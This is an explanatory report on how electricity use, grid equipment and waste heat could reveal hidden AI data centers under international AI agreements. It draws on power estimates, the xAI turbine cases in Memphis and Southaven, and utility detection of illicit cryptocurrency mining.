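# Electric power and waste heat as signs of hidden AI computing

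## The claim, and how computing turns into power and heat

Companies train and run the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems in data centers, which are buildings filled with specialised chips. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks their construction through satellite images and permits, puts the largest by power, Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, at 1,037 megawatts (MW) for the computing equipment alone, enough for a city like San Diego. Nearly all of that electricity turns into heat, which the operator has to remove from the building. Arms control researchers have therefore proposed that states could use power supply and waste heat to find AI computing that other states have not disclosed. It is much less clear how well this would work against a government that tries to hide these signs.

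*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a deterrence standoff called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. A state that tries to gain sole control of superintelligence (AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) must expect its rivals to sabotage the project, by hacking or, if that isn't enough, by missile. The threat works only while rivals can reach the project. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) defends the idea by arguing that frontier AI development needs data centers so large and so hot that a state cannot easily put them underground to escape conventional attack.

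A month earlier, the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold had argued in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that rivals' progress is harder to observe than MAIM assumes. He considers chips and data centers poor proxies for progress because a better algorithm can substitute for hardware. His example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model of January 2025 that cost far less to develop than its American counterparts. He adds that breakthroughs may happen too fast for spies to report them in time, that monitoring work spread over many laboratories strains intelligence services, and that spying can itself provoke escalation. A state that misreads the evidence might sabotage a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. In their reply to Arnold, Hendrycks and Khoja grant that poor visibility raises the odds of conflict, but hold that it would do so in any race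 to superintelligence, with or without MAIM.

The two essays mostly address different questions, and neither settles whether a state could run a large cluster of AI chips without anyone finding it. Hendrycks and Khoja's claim is about destroying a data center that the attacker has already found. Arnold worries about judging what a rival has achieved, which would be hard even if the location of every data center were known. His essay mentions energy only as one more thing to track.

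Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) note in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* that deterrence depends on locating a rival's computing, just as a treaty does. A threat of sabotage needs a target. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) observe in *How to Catch a GPU* that if inspectors cannot find hidden facilities, they monitor only the computing that states choose to show them. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause between two countries. In his model, the agreement holds only while each side can still respond to a secret advance by the other, which he calls a breakout. The word also fits the physical step that would make such an advance possible, a move from an agreed, exposed arrangement of computing to one that is hardened, hidden or dispersed over many sites.

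### Surviving attack, hiding a site, hiding its work

Discussions of breakout tend to conflate three aims: making a site able to survive attack, hiding its location, and hiding what a visible site is doing.

A hardened site is built to survive an attack even if everyone knows where it is, as missile silos were for decades. Hendrycks and colleagues hold that no one can currently defend an above-ground data center from hypersonic missiles, so a state might consider burying its own. They argue that a buried data center would take three to five times as long to build as usual, cost several hundred billion dollars in total, and be much harder to cool than smaller underground installations. Adding ten times as many chips later would also be very hard, and rivals would have years to sabotage the construction. They do not explain how they arrived at the three-to-five multiple, and most of their objections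 concern cost and delay, which a rich and patient government might accept. However, burying a data center does not protect its power supply, and the escalation ladder in the same paper includes strikes on the power plants that feed a data center.

Hardening would matter even if it worked badly. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that mere rumors of it could alarm a rival, and they propose formal understandings against it, similar to the 1972 treaty that limited missile defenses. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, deterrence would rest on the threat of missile strikes alone, which would be dangerously unstable.

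An undeclared site, which its owner has not disclosed to the other party or to inspectors, could be a plain warehouse with no protection. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) distinguishes undeclared data centers from chips concealed inside declared ones, for instance in secret rooms. Power and heat are relevant to both cases, since extra chips in a declared building raise its load above what the declared equipment should draw.

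Power use and waste heat are much weaker evidence of what a known site is doing. At the same load, the same chips give off the same heat whether they train a forbidden model or answer customers' questions. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, treat locating computing and verifying its use as separate goals. They expect that non-invasive measurements such as power consumption will rarely be enough to classify what chips are doing when a well-resourced state is trying to deceive inspectors.

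Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for secret buildings. Few companies make the chips, and developers are learning to train one model across many sites, so no single building has to stand out. Tracking is probably the better first line of defense for newly made chips, but it does less about chips already sold. Using Epoch AI's ownership data, Koopmanschap and Barten find a known owner for 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier AI chips. They think further tracing would still leave on the order of a million unaccounted for. If each of those matched an Nvidia H100, the field's common unit, they would fill ten clusters of 100,000, and finding them would require searching for the buildings that house them.

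### The energy balance

A processor does no lasting mechanical work and stores almost no energy. Current moves charge through its transistors and wires, and their resistance turns the electrical energy into heat. Fans and pumps set air and water moving, and friction turns that motion into heat as well. A little energy leaves the site as light in optical fibers, too little to matter. So once a building has reached its working temperature,

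electric power in ≈ heat out.

This balance also includes the cooling plant. A chiller uses electricity to pump heat outdoors, and that electricity becomes heat that is released with the rest. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for sizing data centers similarly puts a site's cooling capacity above the power of its computing equipment, because power supplies and lighting also warm the building. Koopmanschap and Barten use one number, 10 MW, for both the electricity and the heat of a facility with the computing speed of 10,000 H100s.

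An observer can therefore look for the same energy twice, as electricity going in and as heat coming out. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) suggests monitoring energy consumption, through grid data obtained by espionage or with devices that measure grid activity, and using infrared imaging to detect the heat. An observer can also compare the two. A site with far more cooling equipment than its grid connection would need probably has another source of power, and an operator who generates electricity on site adds the generators' waste heat to that of the chips. Rock or seawater around the computers changes where the heat emerges and how concentrated it is, but not how much there is.

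The balance gives the size of a load but not its purpose, which limits every method that relies on it. Most electrical equipment ends up heating its surroundings. An aluminum smelter stores part of its electricity in the metal as chemical energy, but a cryptocurrency mine heats the air just as a data center drawing the same power would. Koopmanschap and Barten cite US government figures for individual mining sites of up to 500 MW. Loads and buildings like these make up the reference class, the ordinary things that a hidden AI facility could be mistaken for.

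### From chips to megawatts

Published figures for the power of a data center can refer to different quantities. IT power is the electricity used by the chips, servers and network equipment. Epoch AI also includes data storage and leaves out cooling. Facility power adds cooling, losses in power conversion, and lighting. The ratio of facility power to IT power is called power usage effectiveness, or PUE, and is usually given as an average over a year. Epoch AI uses the peak value, which is slightly higher because cooling equipment works hardest on hot days. By default, it assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the giant cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for other operators.

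In practice the range is a little wider. Epoch AI puts facility power at 20 to 50 percent above IT power. The 96 sites it covers have a combined 15.1 gigawatts (GW) of IT power and 19.6 GW of facility power, a ratio of 1.3. These figures are capacities, the most the sites can draw. Average draw is typically 60 to 80 percent of capacity because of idle time and maintenance.

The usual unit of computing capacity is the H100-equivalent. Epoch AI adds up the peak speed of a site's chips, in operations per second on 8-bit numbers, and divides the total by that of one H100. The unit doesn't account for memory or the network between the chips, so two sites with the same count may differ in what they can train.

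In a cluster of 100,000 actual H100s, the chips draw 700 watts each, or 70 MW in total. Patel and Nishball (2024), in *100,000 H100 Clusters*, add 575 watts per chip for the other parts of the server, such as ordinary processors, network cards and power supplies, and then about 10 percent for switches, storage and the rest. That comes to roughly 140 MW, though they give the total as about 150 MW. Epoch AI has multiplied the chips' rated power by 1.82, which gives 127 MW before cooling. Its newer method multiplies server power by 1.14 to cover equipment outside the servers, which gives 145 MW using Patel and Nishball's server figure. Teague and colleagues also settle on about 150 MW. These estimates run from about 130 to 150 MW, or 1.3 to 1.5 kilowatts (kW) per H100. Koopmanschap and Barten's 10 MW for 10,000 H100s is a rounder and lower figure, at 1 kW each.

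The standard example is 150 MW of IT power for 100,000 H100-equivalents. At Epoch's average ratio, this cluster needs about 195 MW of facility power, or 180 to 225 MW across the range of overheads. If its average draw were 60 to 80 percent of the 195 MW, a meter on the supply line would show an average of 117 to 156 MW over a year. An analyst who counted cooling units and one who read the meter might therefore differ by 40 percent without either making a mistake. A cluster that trains without pause would have an average draw closer to its capacity. Patel and Nishball estimate that the cluster they describe consumes 1.59 terawatt-hours a year, equal to a steady 181 MW, which presumably includes cooling.

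For the GB200, a newer Nvidia system, Epoch AI estimates peak facility power by multiplying chip power by 1.53 for the rest of the server, by 1.14 for other IT equipment and by 1.4 for the facility. The product is 2.44, so the AI chips use about 41 percent of peak facility power. Estimating a hidden site's load from the chips' rated power alone would therefore give less than half of the real figure.

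### Newer chips need less power

The conversion between power and computing changes over time, because each generation of chips performs more operations per watt. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, an entry updated in September 2026, shows the change at a single campus in Nebraska. Epoch estimates that the site holds 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 MW of IT power, or about 1.2 kW each. Epoch projects 904,000 on 395 MW in the third quarter of 2028, or about 0.44 kW each. Every building has the same 79 MW, and dividing that by the computing each one adds shows a steeper decline than the campus averages do.

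| Building | Start of operation | H100-equivalents added | IT power per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 40,000 | 2.0 kW |
| 2 | November 2024 | 48,000 | 1.6 kW |
| 3 | June 2026 (estimate) | 111,000 | 0.7 kW |
| 4 | January 2028 (projection) | 304,000 | 0.26 kW |
| 5 | July 2028 (projection) | 401,000 | 0.20 kW |

The last two rows are less certain because the ground for buildings 4 and 5 was still empty in May 2026. Where Epoch AI has no direct information on a site's chips, it infers them from what the owner is likely to have at the time. The first three rows are also estimates, but of buildings that exist, and they already show power per H100-equivalent falling by almost two thirds in a little over two years. Present levels at other sites are in between. Epoch AI's figures work out to 0.85 kW per H100-equivalent at Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's site in Memphis, and 1.27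 kW at New Carlisle.

The 150 MW example therefore describes a cluster of the H100 generation. A state that broke out with newer hardware would have less power and heat to hide. A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would need 44 MW of IT power at the average efficiency Epoch projects for Omaha, and about 20 MW with the hardware it expects in the fifth building.

Whether that helps the evader depends on how much computing the evader needs. A secret project that had to keep pace with the open frontier would have to grow with it, and the largest sites already hold around a million H100-equivalents each. A project that only had to exceed a fixed limit would need fewer megawatts every year. Koopmanschap and Barten expect better algorithms to reduce that need further by lowering the computing that dangerous capabilities require. They estimate that satellites reliably reveal undisguised data centers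 of about 10 MW or more. A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents on 2028 hardware would be twice that size, compared with fifteen times for one built from H100s.

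## Supplying the electricity: grid connections, substations and on-site generation

Including overhead, the 150 MW example needs about 195 MW, and a site with 1 GW of IT power needs about 1.3 GW. Ordinary building wiring cannot carry that much power. The current in a three-phase supply equals the power divided by the voltage and by the square root of three, so 195 MW requires about 235,000 amperes at 480 volts, a usual voltage in large American buildings, but only about 800 amperes at 138,000 volts. Engineers therefore bring the power in at high voltage and reduce the voltage as close to the computers as they can. Much of the equipment for this stands outdoors.

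### From the transmission line to the computers

A transmission line carries power to a large site's substation, a fenced yard where transformers lower the voltage and circuit breakers can cut the supply. Cabinets of smaller breakers, called switchgear, then divide the power among the buildings. If the grid fails, batteries supply power until diesel generators reach full speed and take over.

The table lists typical equipment for both sites. The quantities are calculated from 195 MW and 1.3 GW, with one spare transformer. The waiting times are rules of thumb for commercial buyers in the United States in recent years, and they vary considerably between orders.

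| Equipment | 150 MW site | 1 GW site | Usual wait | Seen from above | Paperwork |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transmission line | One or two circuits at 138 or 230 kilovolts | Two or more circuits at 345 kilovolts or higher | Several years for a new route, less for a short spur | Towers and a cleared strip | Route approval, land rights |
| Substation | A few hectares | Ten hectares or more, often in several yards | One to three years | Gravel yard with steel frames | Grid connection study, building permit |
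| Large transformers | 3 of 120 megavolt-amperes | About 12 of the same size | Two to four years | Oil-filled tanks with radiators | Purchase order, heavy-transport permit |
| Switchgear | Dozens of cabinets | Hundreds of cabinets | A year or more | Little, as most of it is indoors | Purchase order, electrical drawings |
| Backup generators | About 80 of 2.5 MW | About 520 of 2.5 MW | One to two years | Rows of containers with exhaust pipes | Air permit, fuel storage permit |
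| Batteries, for one hour at full load | About 50 containers | About 325 containers | Up to a year | Rows of identical containers | Fire and building permits |

Transformers are probably the most useful of these to an analyst. A 120 megavolt-ampere unit, which can carry roughly 120 MW, weighs a hundred tonnes or more. It usually stands in the open because it gives off heat and holds flammable oil, and a fairly small number of factories build such units to order. Counting transformers gives an upper limit on the load. Three of these units cannot deliver much more than 360 MW for long, and an operator who wants one as a spare plans for 240 MW. The actual load may be lower, because utilities install capacity for later growth. Transformers also don't prove that a site is used for computing, since steelworks with electric furnaces have yards that look much the same.

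A missing substation yard also proves little. Cities short of land already put substations inside buildings or below ground. A closed smelter may still have its power line and transformers, so a new occupant could skip the longest waits in the table. Those waits also depend on the market, and a government can shorten them by drawing on reserve stocks or ordering a manufacturer to serve it first. Newer chips weaken the evidence further because they need less power for the same amount of computing. With the hardware that Epoch AI expects in the fifth building at Omaha, 100,000 H100-equivalents would need about 26 MW including overhead, which one transformer of a size common at factories can supply.

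Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* mentions plans for 238 backup diesel generators at one data center of Project Rainier, a project of Amazon and the AI company Anthropic. American law effectively limits such generators to emergencies, because facilities that emit more than 100 tons of pollutants a year face major permitting requirements, and Epoch AI estimates that gigawatt-scale diesels could reach this limit in a few hours. A government could exempt itself and run the generators continuously, but the 150 MW example would then need about 1.2 million liters of diesel a day, or about 35 tanker trucks. An operator could more easily do without backup generators, since a training run can resume from its last saved state after a power cut, so their absence does not rule out AI computing.

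### Gas plants on the site

Many developers now generate their own power, mainly to save time. In Texas they do this to avoid a waiting list for the state grid, as Webb reports in *Amazon to run West Texas data center on massive gas plant* (2026). A country in breakout would have another motive, because power that never crosses the public grid does not appear in the grid's records. But a gas plant's fuel supply, hot exhaust and air pollution would add to the signs the data center already gives off.

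The permit application for one very large plant allows a rough estimate of these emissions. GW Ranch, in Pecos County in West Texas, is a planned 7.65 GW gas plant that will feed a data center campus and, at least at first, have no grid connection. The *Plain Language Summary for New Source Review (NSR) Initial Application*, published by the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (TCEQ), lists proposed emissions of 33.2 million tons of greenhouse gases and 2,830 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. In proportion, the 150 MW example would emit about 850,000 tons of greenhouse gases and 72 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, and the 1 GW site about 5.6 million and 480 tons. The nitrogen oxide figures assume catalytic controls. According to figures that the programmer Simon Willison reproduces for xAI's turbines in Memphis, such controls cut the concentration in the exhaust from 9 parts per million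 to 2, so an operator who left them out would emit four or five times as much nitrogen oxides.

The greenhouse gas figure also implies that the turbines convert about 40 percent of the fuel's energy into electricity. They burn about 490 MW of gas to generate 195 MW of electricity and release the other 295 MW as heat, mostly in exhaust at several hundred degrees Celsius. The computers and their cooling plant also release the 195 MW as heat. A site with its own gas plant gives off about two and a half times as much heat as the same site on the grid, and the hottest of it leaves through a few stacks.

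A site that generates its own power from gas needs a pipeline to supply it. Pacifico Energy (2026), the developer of GW Ranch, plans a 15-mile pipeline to carry a billion cubic feet a day, enough to generate about 5 GW at 40 percent efficiency. The 150 MW example would need about 39 million cubic feet a day. Unless the site is on an existing pipeline, the builder has to dig a trench for a new one, which analysts can trace back to the source in satellite images.

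Private plants large enough to supply the 1 GW site are no longer unusual in Texas. The Texas Tribune's *Data centers are building their own gas power plants in Texas* (2025) describes a plan for 1,200 MW on an old ranch near New Braunfels. Large turbines are slow to obtain. GE Vernova reported a backlog of 83 GW in January 2026, and Mitsubishi Power had already booked most of its production for 2027 and 2028, according to Power 107's *Surge in gas-fired power for data centers, with Texas leading*. NRG and LandBridge have begun the air permit application and grid connection requests for a possible 1.1 GW plant, which they expect to operate by the end of 2029, as Raffetto reports in *NRG, LandBridge to Explore Texas Gas Plant for Data Centers*. Pacifico had already secured its turbines when it announced its permit in January 2026, but it did not expect its first power until the first half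 of 2027.

### The turbines at Memphis and Southaven

Smaller turbines on trailers can be delivered much faster. xAI (now SpaceXAI) announced in June 2024 that it would build the "world's largest supercomputer" in Memphis, Tennessee, and soon began installing gas turbines. Local people noticed them first, according to *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI*, a chronology by the Southern Environmental Law Center, a legal nonprofit that opposes the turbines. When the center asked the Shelby County Health Department for the site's permits in August 2024, the department had none. xAI applied for a permit to run 15 turbines in January 2025.

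In April 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center and its flight partner, SouthWings, photographed 35 turbines from the air. Mayor Paul Young then said that xAI had told him it was operating only 15. Days later the two groups flew over again with a thermal camera. The center's *Resistance to Elon Musk’s xAI facility in South Memphis gets stronger* reports that 33 of the 35 turbines were giving off significant heat, which meant that they were running. None of the turbines had a permit at the time, and the pending application covered only 15.

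xAI's defense was that the turbines did not need permits. Willison reproduces a webinar speaker's argument that the rules let temporary sources stay in place for up to 364 days a year. The health department also held that temporary turbines were exempt, and in July 2025 it issued a permit for 15 turbines. The law center writes that xAI removed the unpermitted turbines after the NAACP, a civil rights organization, gave notice in June that it intended to sue. The removal seems to have taken longer than this account suggests, because Ars Technica's *xAI data center gets air permit to run 15 turbines* reports that thermal images from 1 July showed 24 turbines still on the site. In December the county's air pollution board dismissed the center's appeals as moot.

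By then xAI had done the same across the state line. In July 2025 an affiliate bought a former power plant site in Southaven, Mississippi, to supply the second Memphis data center, Colossus 2. The first public sign that turbines were running there was their noise, which neighbors complained about in November. The Senate Environment and Public Works Committee's *xAI operated dozens of unpermitted gas turbines in vulnerable communities* reports 27 turbines, still on their delivery trailers, with a total capacity of nearly 500 MW. That is enough for two and a half of the 150 MW examples. The turbines began operating about four months after the land purchase, whereas a buyer would normally wait years for the transformers that a comparable grid connection needs.

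Floodlight flew a thermal drone over xAI's site in Southaven, Mississippi, in late January 2026 for *'A different set of rules'*. Experts who examined the images found 15 unpermitted turbines running, and public records showed that 18 of the 27 turbines had run at some point since November. The state regulator said that Mississippi law exempted them as mobile units. The federal Environmental Protection Agency had written in January that such turbines needed permits, but it referred questions about these ones to the local authorities. xAI did not respond. In March the state approved 41 turbines for the site. The NAACP sued in April, and in May it asked the court to order xAI to shut the turbines down.

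The thermal images showed how many turbines were running, contradicting a public statement. Both sites were already known by then, since the Memphis data center's location was publicly known and neighbors had reported the turbines at both places before the thermal flights. Air pollution was a weaker clue. The law center's chronology cites a study of NASA data in which nitrogen dioxide was 3 percent higher after xAI's arrival, too small a change in an industrial city to identify a particular building.

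A visible power plant can still help an analyst estimate the computing behind it. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's notes on Colossus 2. In them, Epoch AI concludes that 110,000 Nvidia GB200 chips were operating, based on turbines that looked connected, a battery yard that looked complete and some posts by xAI's owner, Elon Musk.

### Solar panels, rivers and reactors

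Solar panels burn no fuel but take up a lot of land. If they average a quarter of their rated output, supplying 195 MW requires about 780 MW of panels on 15 to 20 square kilometers, plus batteries for the night. Pacifico plans nearly as much solar at GW Ranch, 750 MW, only to supplement other generation. The 1 GW site would need more than 100 square kilometers of panels. No one could hide arrays this large from a satellite, but solar farms are common, so an analyst would still have to work out where the power goes. Panels near a data center may not supply it. Epoch AI notes that the 250 MW of solar Microsoft plans at its Mount Pleasant site is meant to match the data center's gas power with carbon-free power, while gas powers the data center itself.

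A hydroelectric plant's output depends on the flow of water and the height it falls. With a drop of 100 meters and 90 percent efficiency, generating 195 MW takes about 220 cubic meters of water per second, the flow of a fair-sized river. A new dam on that scale would be obvious. A data center powered by an existing dam would be harder to spot, because it could sit beside the dam and need only a short power line, and the dam's appearance wouldn't change. An analyst would have to notice that less electricity was reaching the grid.

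Scher and Thiergart base their case that covert generation is possible partly on the US Navy's reactors, which they say number at least 100 and have electrical outputs from tens to low hundreds of megawatts. They conclude that a state could feasibly, though not easily, set up hundreds of megawatts of generation in secret for a training run spread over many sites. They make the argument in two sentences and do not explain how such a plant would be fueled, cooled or assembled on land.

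Nuclear fuel would make an evader's power supply easier to hide, because a reactor needs no pipeline and produces no exhaust. At an efficiency of one third, generating 195 MW of electricity takes 585 MW of reactor heat, which consumes about a quarter of a tonne of uranium-235 a year. American naval cores hold enough highly enriched uranium to last for decades. A nuclear-armed state already has the uranium, but other states would first have to enrich some, and foreign intelligence services watch for enrichment at least as closely as they watch for data centers.

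The reactor plant has to reject 390 MW of heat, twice as much as the data center it serves, so its cooling system would be larger than that of the computers. A ship discharges this heat into the sea. On land, the operator needs either cooling towers or about 9 cubic meters of water per second, which the plant returns 10 degrees warmer.

Building the plant would be even harder to keep secret. Existing naval reactors are mostly inside warships, where steam drives the propellers through gears, so a land version would need bigger generators. A submarine's plant delivers a few tens of megawatts, so supplying 195 MW would take several. Taking them from the fleet would put ships out of service, and new ones need pressure vessels from specialised factories, heavy shielding and years of work. Russia took about twelve years to complete the *Akademik Lomonosov*, a floating power station that supplies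 70 MW from two icebreaker-type reactors. The scenario is most plausible at a naval yard, where observers already expect reactors, guards and warm water. Elsewhere, the reactor would probably attract more attention than the data center it powered.

### Two commercial secrets

Companies sometimes hide projects from competitors and neighbors, and these cases give a rough test of what outsiders can learn from records. Amazon did not disclose that it was the customer for the GW Ranch plant until August 2026, although Pacifico had advertised the plant's permit in January. After Amazon filed construction permits for three data centers in the area, the market intelligence company Cleanview used satellite images to connect them to the plant, CTV News reported. Amazon confirmed its involvement within days. Cleanview writes that the identification took a few hours but relied on a database that had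 taken thousands of hours to build.

Either kind of evidence might have misled on its own. The San Antonio Current explains that the plant and the campus count as separate entities, so Amazon can get the air permits of a minor polluter for the campus. Someone who read only those permits could miss the largest gas plant in the country next door. Developers can also get permits long before they build. Texas approved more than 5 GW of gas power for the developer Fermi America, whose website claimed that the first stage of construction on its data center was complete. Cleanview compared satellite images in April 2026 and found that the company had not started putting up any of the data center buildings.

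Applied Digital (2026), a developer in Dallas, announced in January that it had broken ground on Delta Forge 1, a 430 MW campus in the southern United States, but withheld the location. Its chief executive, Wes Cummins, said that the small town was not ready for national attention and that the company would name it by February, according to Tom's Hardware's *New AI data center buildout being done in secret location*. Michigan Public's *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs* (2026) found that at least five state senators, the local tax assessor and every member of the board that negotiated the deal had signed nondisclosure agreements. Some agreements for the project dated from December 2024. Cummins told Michigan Public's reporter that the main reason was securities law, since news of a new campus could affect the share price.

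Outsiders found the Delta Forge 1 site ten weeks before the state announced the project. On 16 March 2026 Lowe reported in *Could Rapides Parish be home to Louisiana's next big data center project?* that Applied Digital had bought 672 acres near the town of Boyce in December. The local development authority had since created a special district around the land, and the company was advertising for a director of site operations in nearby Alexandria. Nine days later, Rapides Parish Journal's *Construction at Boyce data center site along I-49* (2026) reported a large white tent visible from the highway and a tax assessment that had risen from $257,350 to about $25.3 million. Neither article used the name Delta Forge 1. The state announced the project at Boyce on 26 May, as Muller reported in *$3.6 billion AI data center campus planned for Rapides Parish* (2026). The announcement gave the first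 phase as 300 MW, which is probably the IT power, with 430 MW as the facility power.

Electricity played almost no part in this discovery. Lowe worked from land, planning and job records, and a local official would say only that the company had "got power worked out" with the utility. The case was also an easy test because Applied Digital bought the land in its own name and recruited openly, which a government hiding a breakout presumably would not do.

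### What a closed state would not publish

Most of this evidence was public because American law required it or because a company wanted to attract investors, staff or customers. A closed state does not have to publish air permits, tax rolls, land sales or grid connection requests, or hold hearings on them. Its officials would still produce many of the same documents, since someone has to approve the connection and order the transformers, but a foreign analyst would need spies to obtain them. Newspapers might not report neighbors' complaints about the noise. No foreign nonprofit could fly a thermal camera over the site, so thermal images, which proved the most useful observation in Memphis, would have to come from a satellite.

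A state that imports gas turbines leaves a record in the manufacturer's order book, and because backlogs run to several years, a large new customer would be noticeable. A state that makes its own equipment avoids this, and China already makes large transformers. In an agreement between the United States and China, Chinese analysts could therefore use public files to check much of what American companies build, while American analysts would depend far more on satellites and agents. Even public files are incomplete, however. Epoch AI warns that some data centers are too obscure for any news report or database, and that the many sites below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of AI computing.

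## Finding an undeclared load in a power system

A government that publishes nothing about a site still has to get electricity to it. If the electricity comes through the public grid, engineers measure it on the way, and the load affects the surrounding grid. An analyst can look for an undeclared site in the national total, in the flow through a particular line or meter, or in second-to-second changes in the load.

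### The national total

Running 150 MW of computing equipment for a year takes 1.3 terawatt-hours (TWh), and overhead raises the site's total to about 1.7 TWh. The United States generates roughly 4,400 TWh a year and China more than 10,000. The site would therefore use about 0.04 percent of American electricity, or less than 0.02 percent of Chinese electricity.

To find such a site in national accounts, an analyst would subtract exports, losses and all known consumption from generation. Uncertainty about the losses alone makes this hopeless. American lines and transformers lose about 5 percent of what power plants send out, or about 220 TWh, and Chinese losses exceed 400 TWh. If the assumed loss rate were wrong by a tenth of a percentage point, the error would be 4.4 TWh in the United States, enough for two and a half such sites, and at least 10 TWh in China, enough for almost six. Utilities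 don't know their losses that well. They usually calculate them as the difference between generation and metered sales, so the power used by an unmetered site would be counted as a loss.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* points to economists who compared China's energy consumption with its reported growth and suspected that officials had exaggerated the growth. That precedent supports looking for a very large program. In the United States, a 1 percent discrepancy would equal about 26 of the 150 MW sites, and in China almost 60. The paper says that coarse energy measurements may detect only large violations.

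The comparison is more useful in a small country. Iceland generates about 20 TWh a year, so one site would add more than 8 percent to its consumption. But a government that hides a data center can also falsify its electricity statistics, and a foreign analyst would notice only with independent figures for fuel deliveries or river flow.

### Meters and substations

Local records are far more sensitive. Suppose a substation serves a town whose demand falls to 150 MW before dawn and peaks at 300 MW in the evening. If someone connects the 150 MW site, which draws 195 MW with overhead, the range becomes 345 to 495 MW. The overnight minimum more than doubles, which no change in weather or household habits could explain. A site this large would more likely have its own substation, so the grid operator would know about the load from the first day but may not know what the customer does with the electricity.

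Most customers use more electricity by day than by night. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, utilities could search their records for a high, continuous load that changes little over the day. Many businesses other than AI data centers also have this kind of load. The sizes in the table are rough values for large examples, except for the figure on cryptocurrency mines.

| Load | Size | How it differs from a training cluster |
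|---|---|---|
| Aluminum smelter | 200 to 1,000 MW or more | Very steady, and metal leaves the site |
| Chip plant | 50 to several hundred MW | Very steady, with deliveries of gases and chemicals |
| Cryptocurrency mine | 75 MW on average at known US sites | Often shuts down when electricity is expensive |
| Paper or chemical plant | 10 to 100 MW or more | Stops for maintenance, and freight comes and goes |
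| Cold store | 0.5 to 5 MW | Uses more in hot weather |
| Ordinary data center | 1 to 100 MW or more | Follows its users' activity slightly |

The average for mines comes from the US Energy Information Administration, which by 2024 had identified 137 of them with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. For data centers, they relied in 2026 on a 2023 estimate by Pilz and Heim of between 335 and 1,325 worldwide above 10 MW, with 70 percent confidence, and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 MW. Pilz and Heim thought the count above 10 MW was probably too low even then, because it left out many company-owned and Chinese facilities, and construction since then has made it more outdated. Epoch AI's list is newer, but its sites average about 200 MW each, and Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that it covers only 15 percent of the world's frontier AI chips. The number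 of data centers between 10 and 100 MW is therefore poorly known, which matters because much of a dispersed program would fall in that range.

An analyst with utility records would do better to check whether each customer's business explains its load. A furniture warehouse that draws 195 MW day and night would be suspicious. The method is weaker for a smelter, whose business would explain such a load. Making a tonne of aluminum takes about 14 megawatt-hours, so a smelter could produce 120,000 tonnes less a year and pass the electricity it saved to the 150 MW site without any change at its meter. The analyst would have to look for the drop in output in shipping or sales records.

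*Verification methods for international AI agreements* lists a similar evasion, putting the data center inside a power plant. Coal plants use perhaps 5 to 8 percent of their own output for pumps, fans and mills, or 150 to 240 MW in a 3,000 MW plant. A cluster inside the fence would roughly double this, but its electricity would not pass through the meter that records what the plant sells. To detect it, inspectors would have to compare the coal burned with the electricity delivered. They could miss a much smaller cluster, since worn turbines or poor fuel might also raise coal use by a few percent.

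Utilities have experience with hidden racks of chips because cryptocurrency miners have run them illegally in several countries. In Malaysia, the national utility, Tenaga Nasional, counted 13,827 premises where miners had stolen electricity between 2020 and August 2025, at a cost of 4.6 billion ringgit, or about $1.1 billion. At a price of around 0.45 ringgit per kilowatt-hour, the average site took about 740 megawatt-hours, the equivalent of drawing 84 kW for a year. The utility can find such small loads because it compares the energy that leaves a local transformer with the total on its customers' meters. Detection can still miss sites, and in Iran it seems to have missed most of them. President Hassan Rouhani suspended all mining for four months in May 2021 because of blackouts, and said that 85 percent of it was unlicensed.

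These utilities were looking for stolen electricity. A government can pay its own bill, or tell the utility not to check a certain meter, and then there is no theft to find.

China is the more worrying example. It banned cryptocurrency mining in 2021, and the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance put the country's share of Bitcoin mining at zero that July and August. The share was back at 22 percent in September and was still 21 percent in January 2022. Bitcoin miners worldwide then drew about 10 to 15 GW, so China's share implies 2 to 3 GW of banned load, about 13 to 20 times the load of the 150 MW site. The Cambridge researchers thought many miners were using off-grid power and small, scattered sites.

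Some local officials may well have known about the mines and tolerated them, so the case doesn't prove that gigawatts of load can escape a determined search. It does suggest that a ban doesn't automatically lead to such a search, even in a country with state-owned grid companies. The Cambridge researchers found the mines through the internet addresses from which miners contact mining pools, the groups that share work and rewards, rather than through electricity use. Miners have to report their results to earn money, but a secret training cluster can work for months without contacting anyone.

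### Reading the Urals grid from a photograph

Without access to a country's utility records, an analyst has to reconstruct the grid from outside. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) did this in the late 1950s for the Soviet nuclear plants in the Urals. At the time, the Soviet Union enriched uranium by gaseous diffusion, which forces uranium gas through thousands of porous barriers and uses enormous amounts of electricity. A plant's output was proportional to its power consumption, so the CIA hoped to estimate output from the power a plant used.

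Lowenhaupt's *The Decryption of a Picture* recounts a case that began in August 1958 with a photograph in the Soviet magazine *Ogonyok*. The photograph showed the control room of the Urals power system in Sverdlovsk, with a diagram of the network on the wall. Censors had taped over the names and meters. Charles Reeves, an engineer who had once controlled Boston's power supply from a similar room, recognized one station by the way its transmission lines were connected, which he had seen in a Soviet trade journal. He identified others by counting their generators and comparing the numbers with what a British delegation had seen in 1957.

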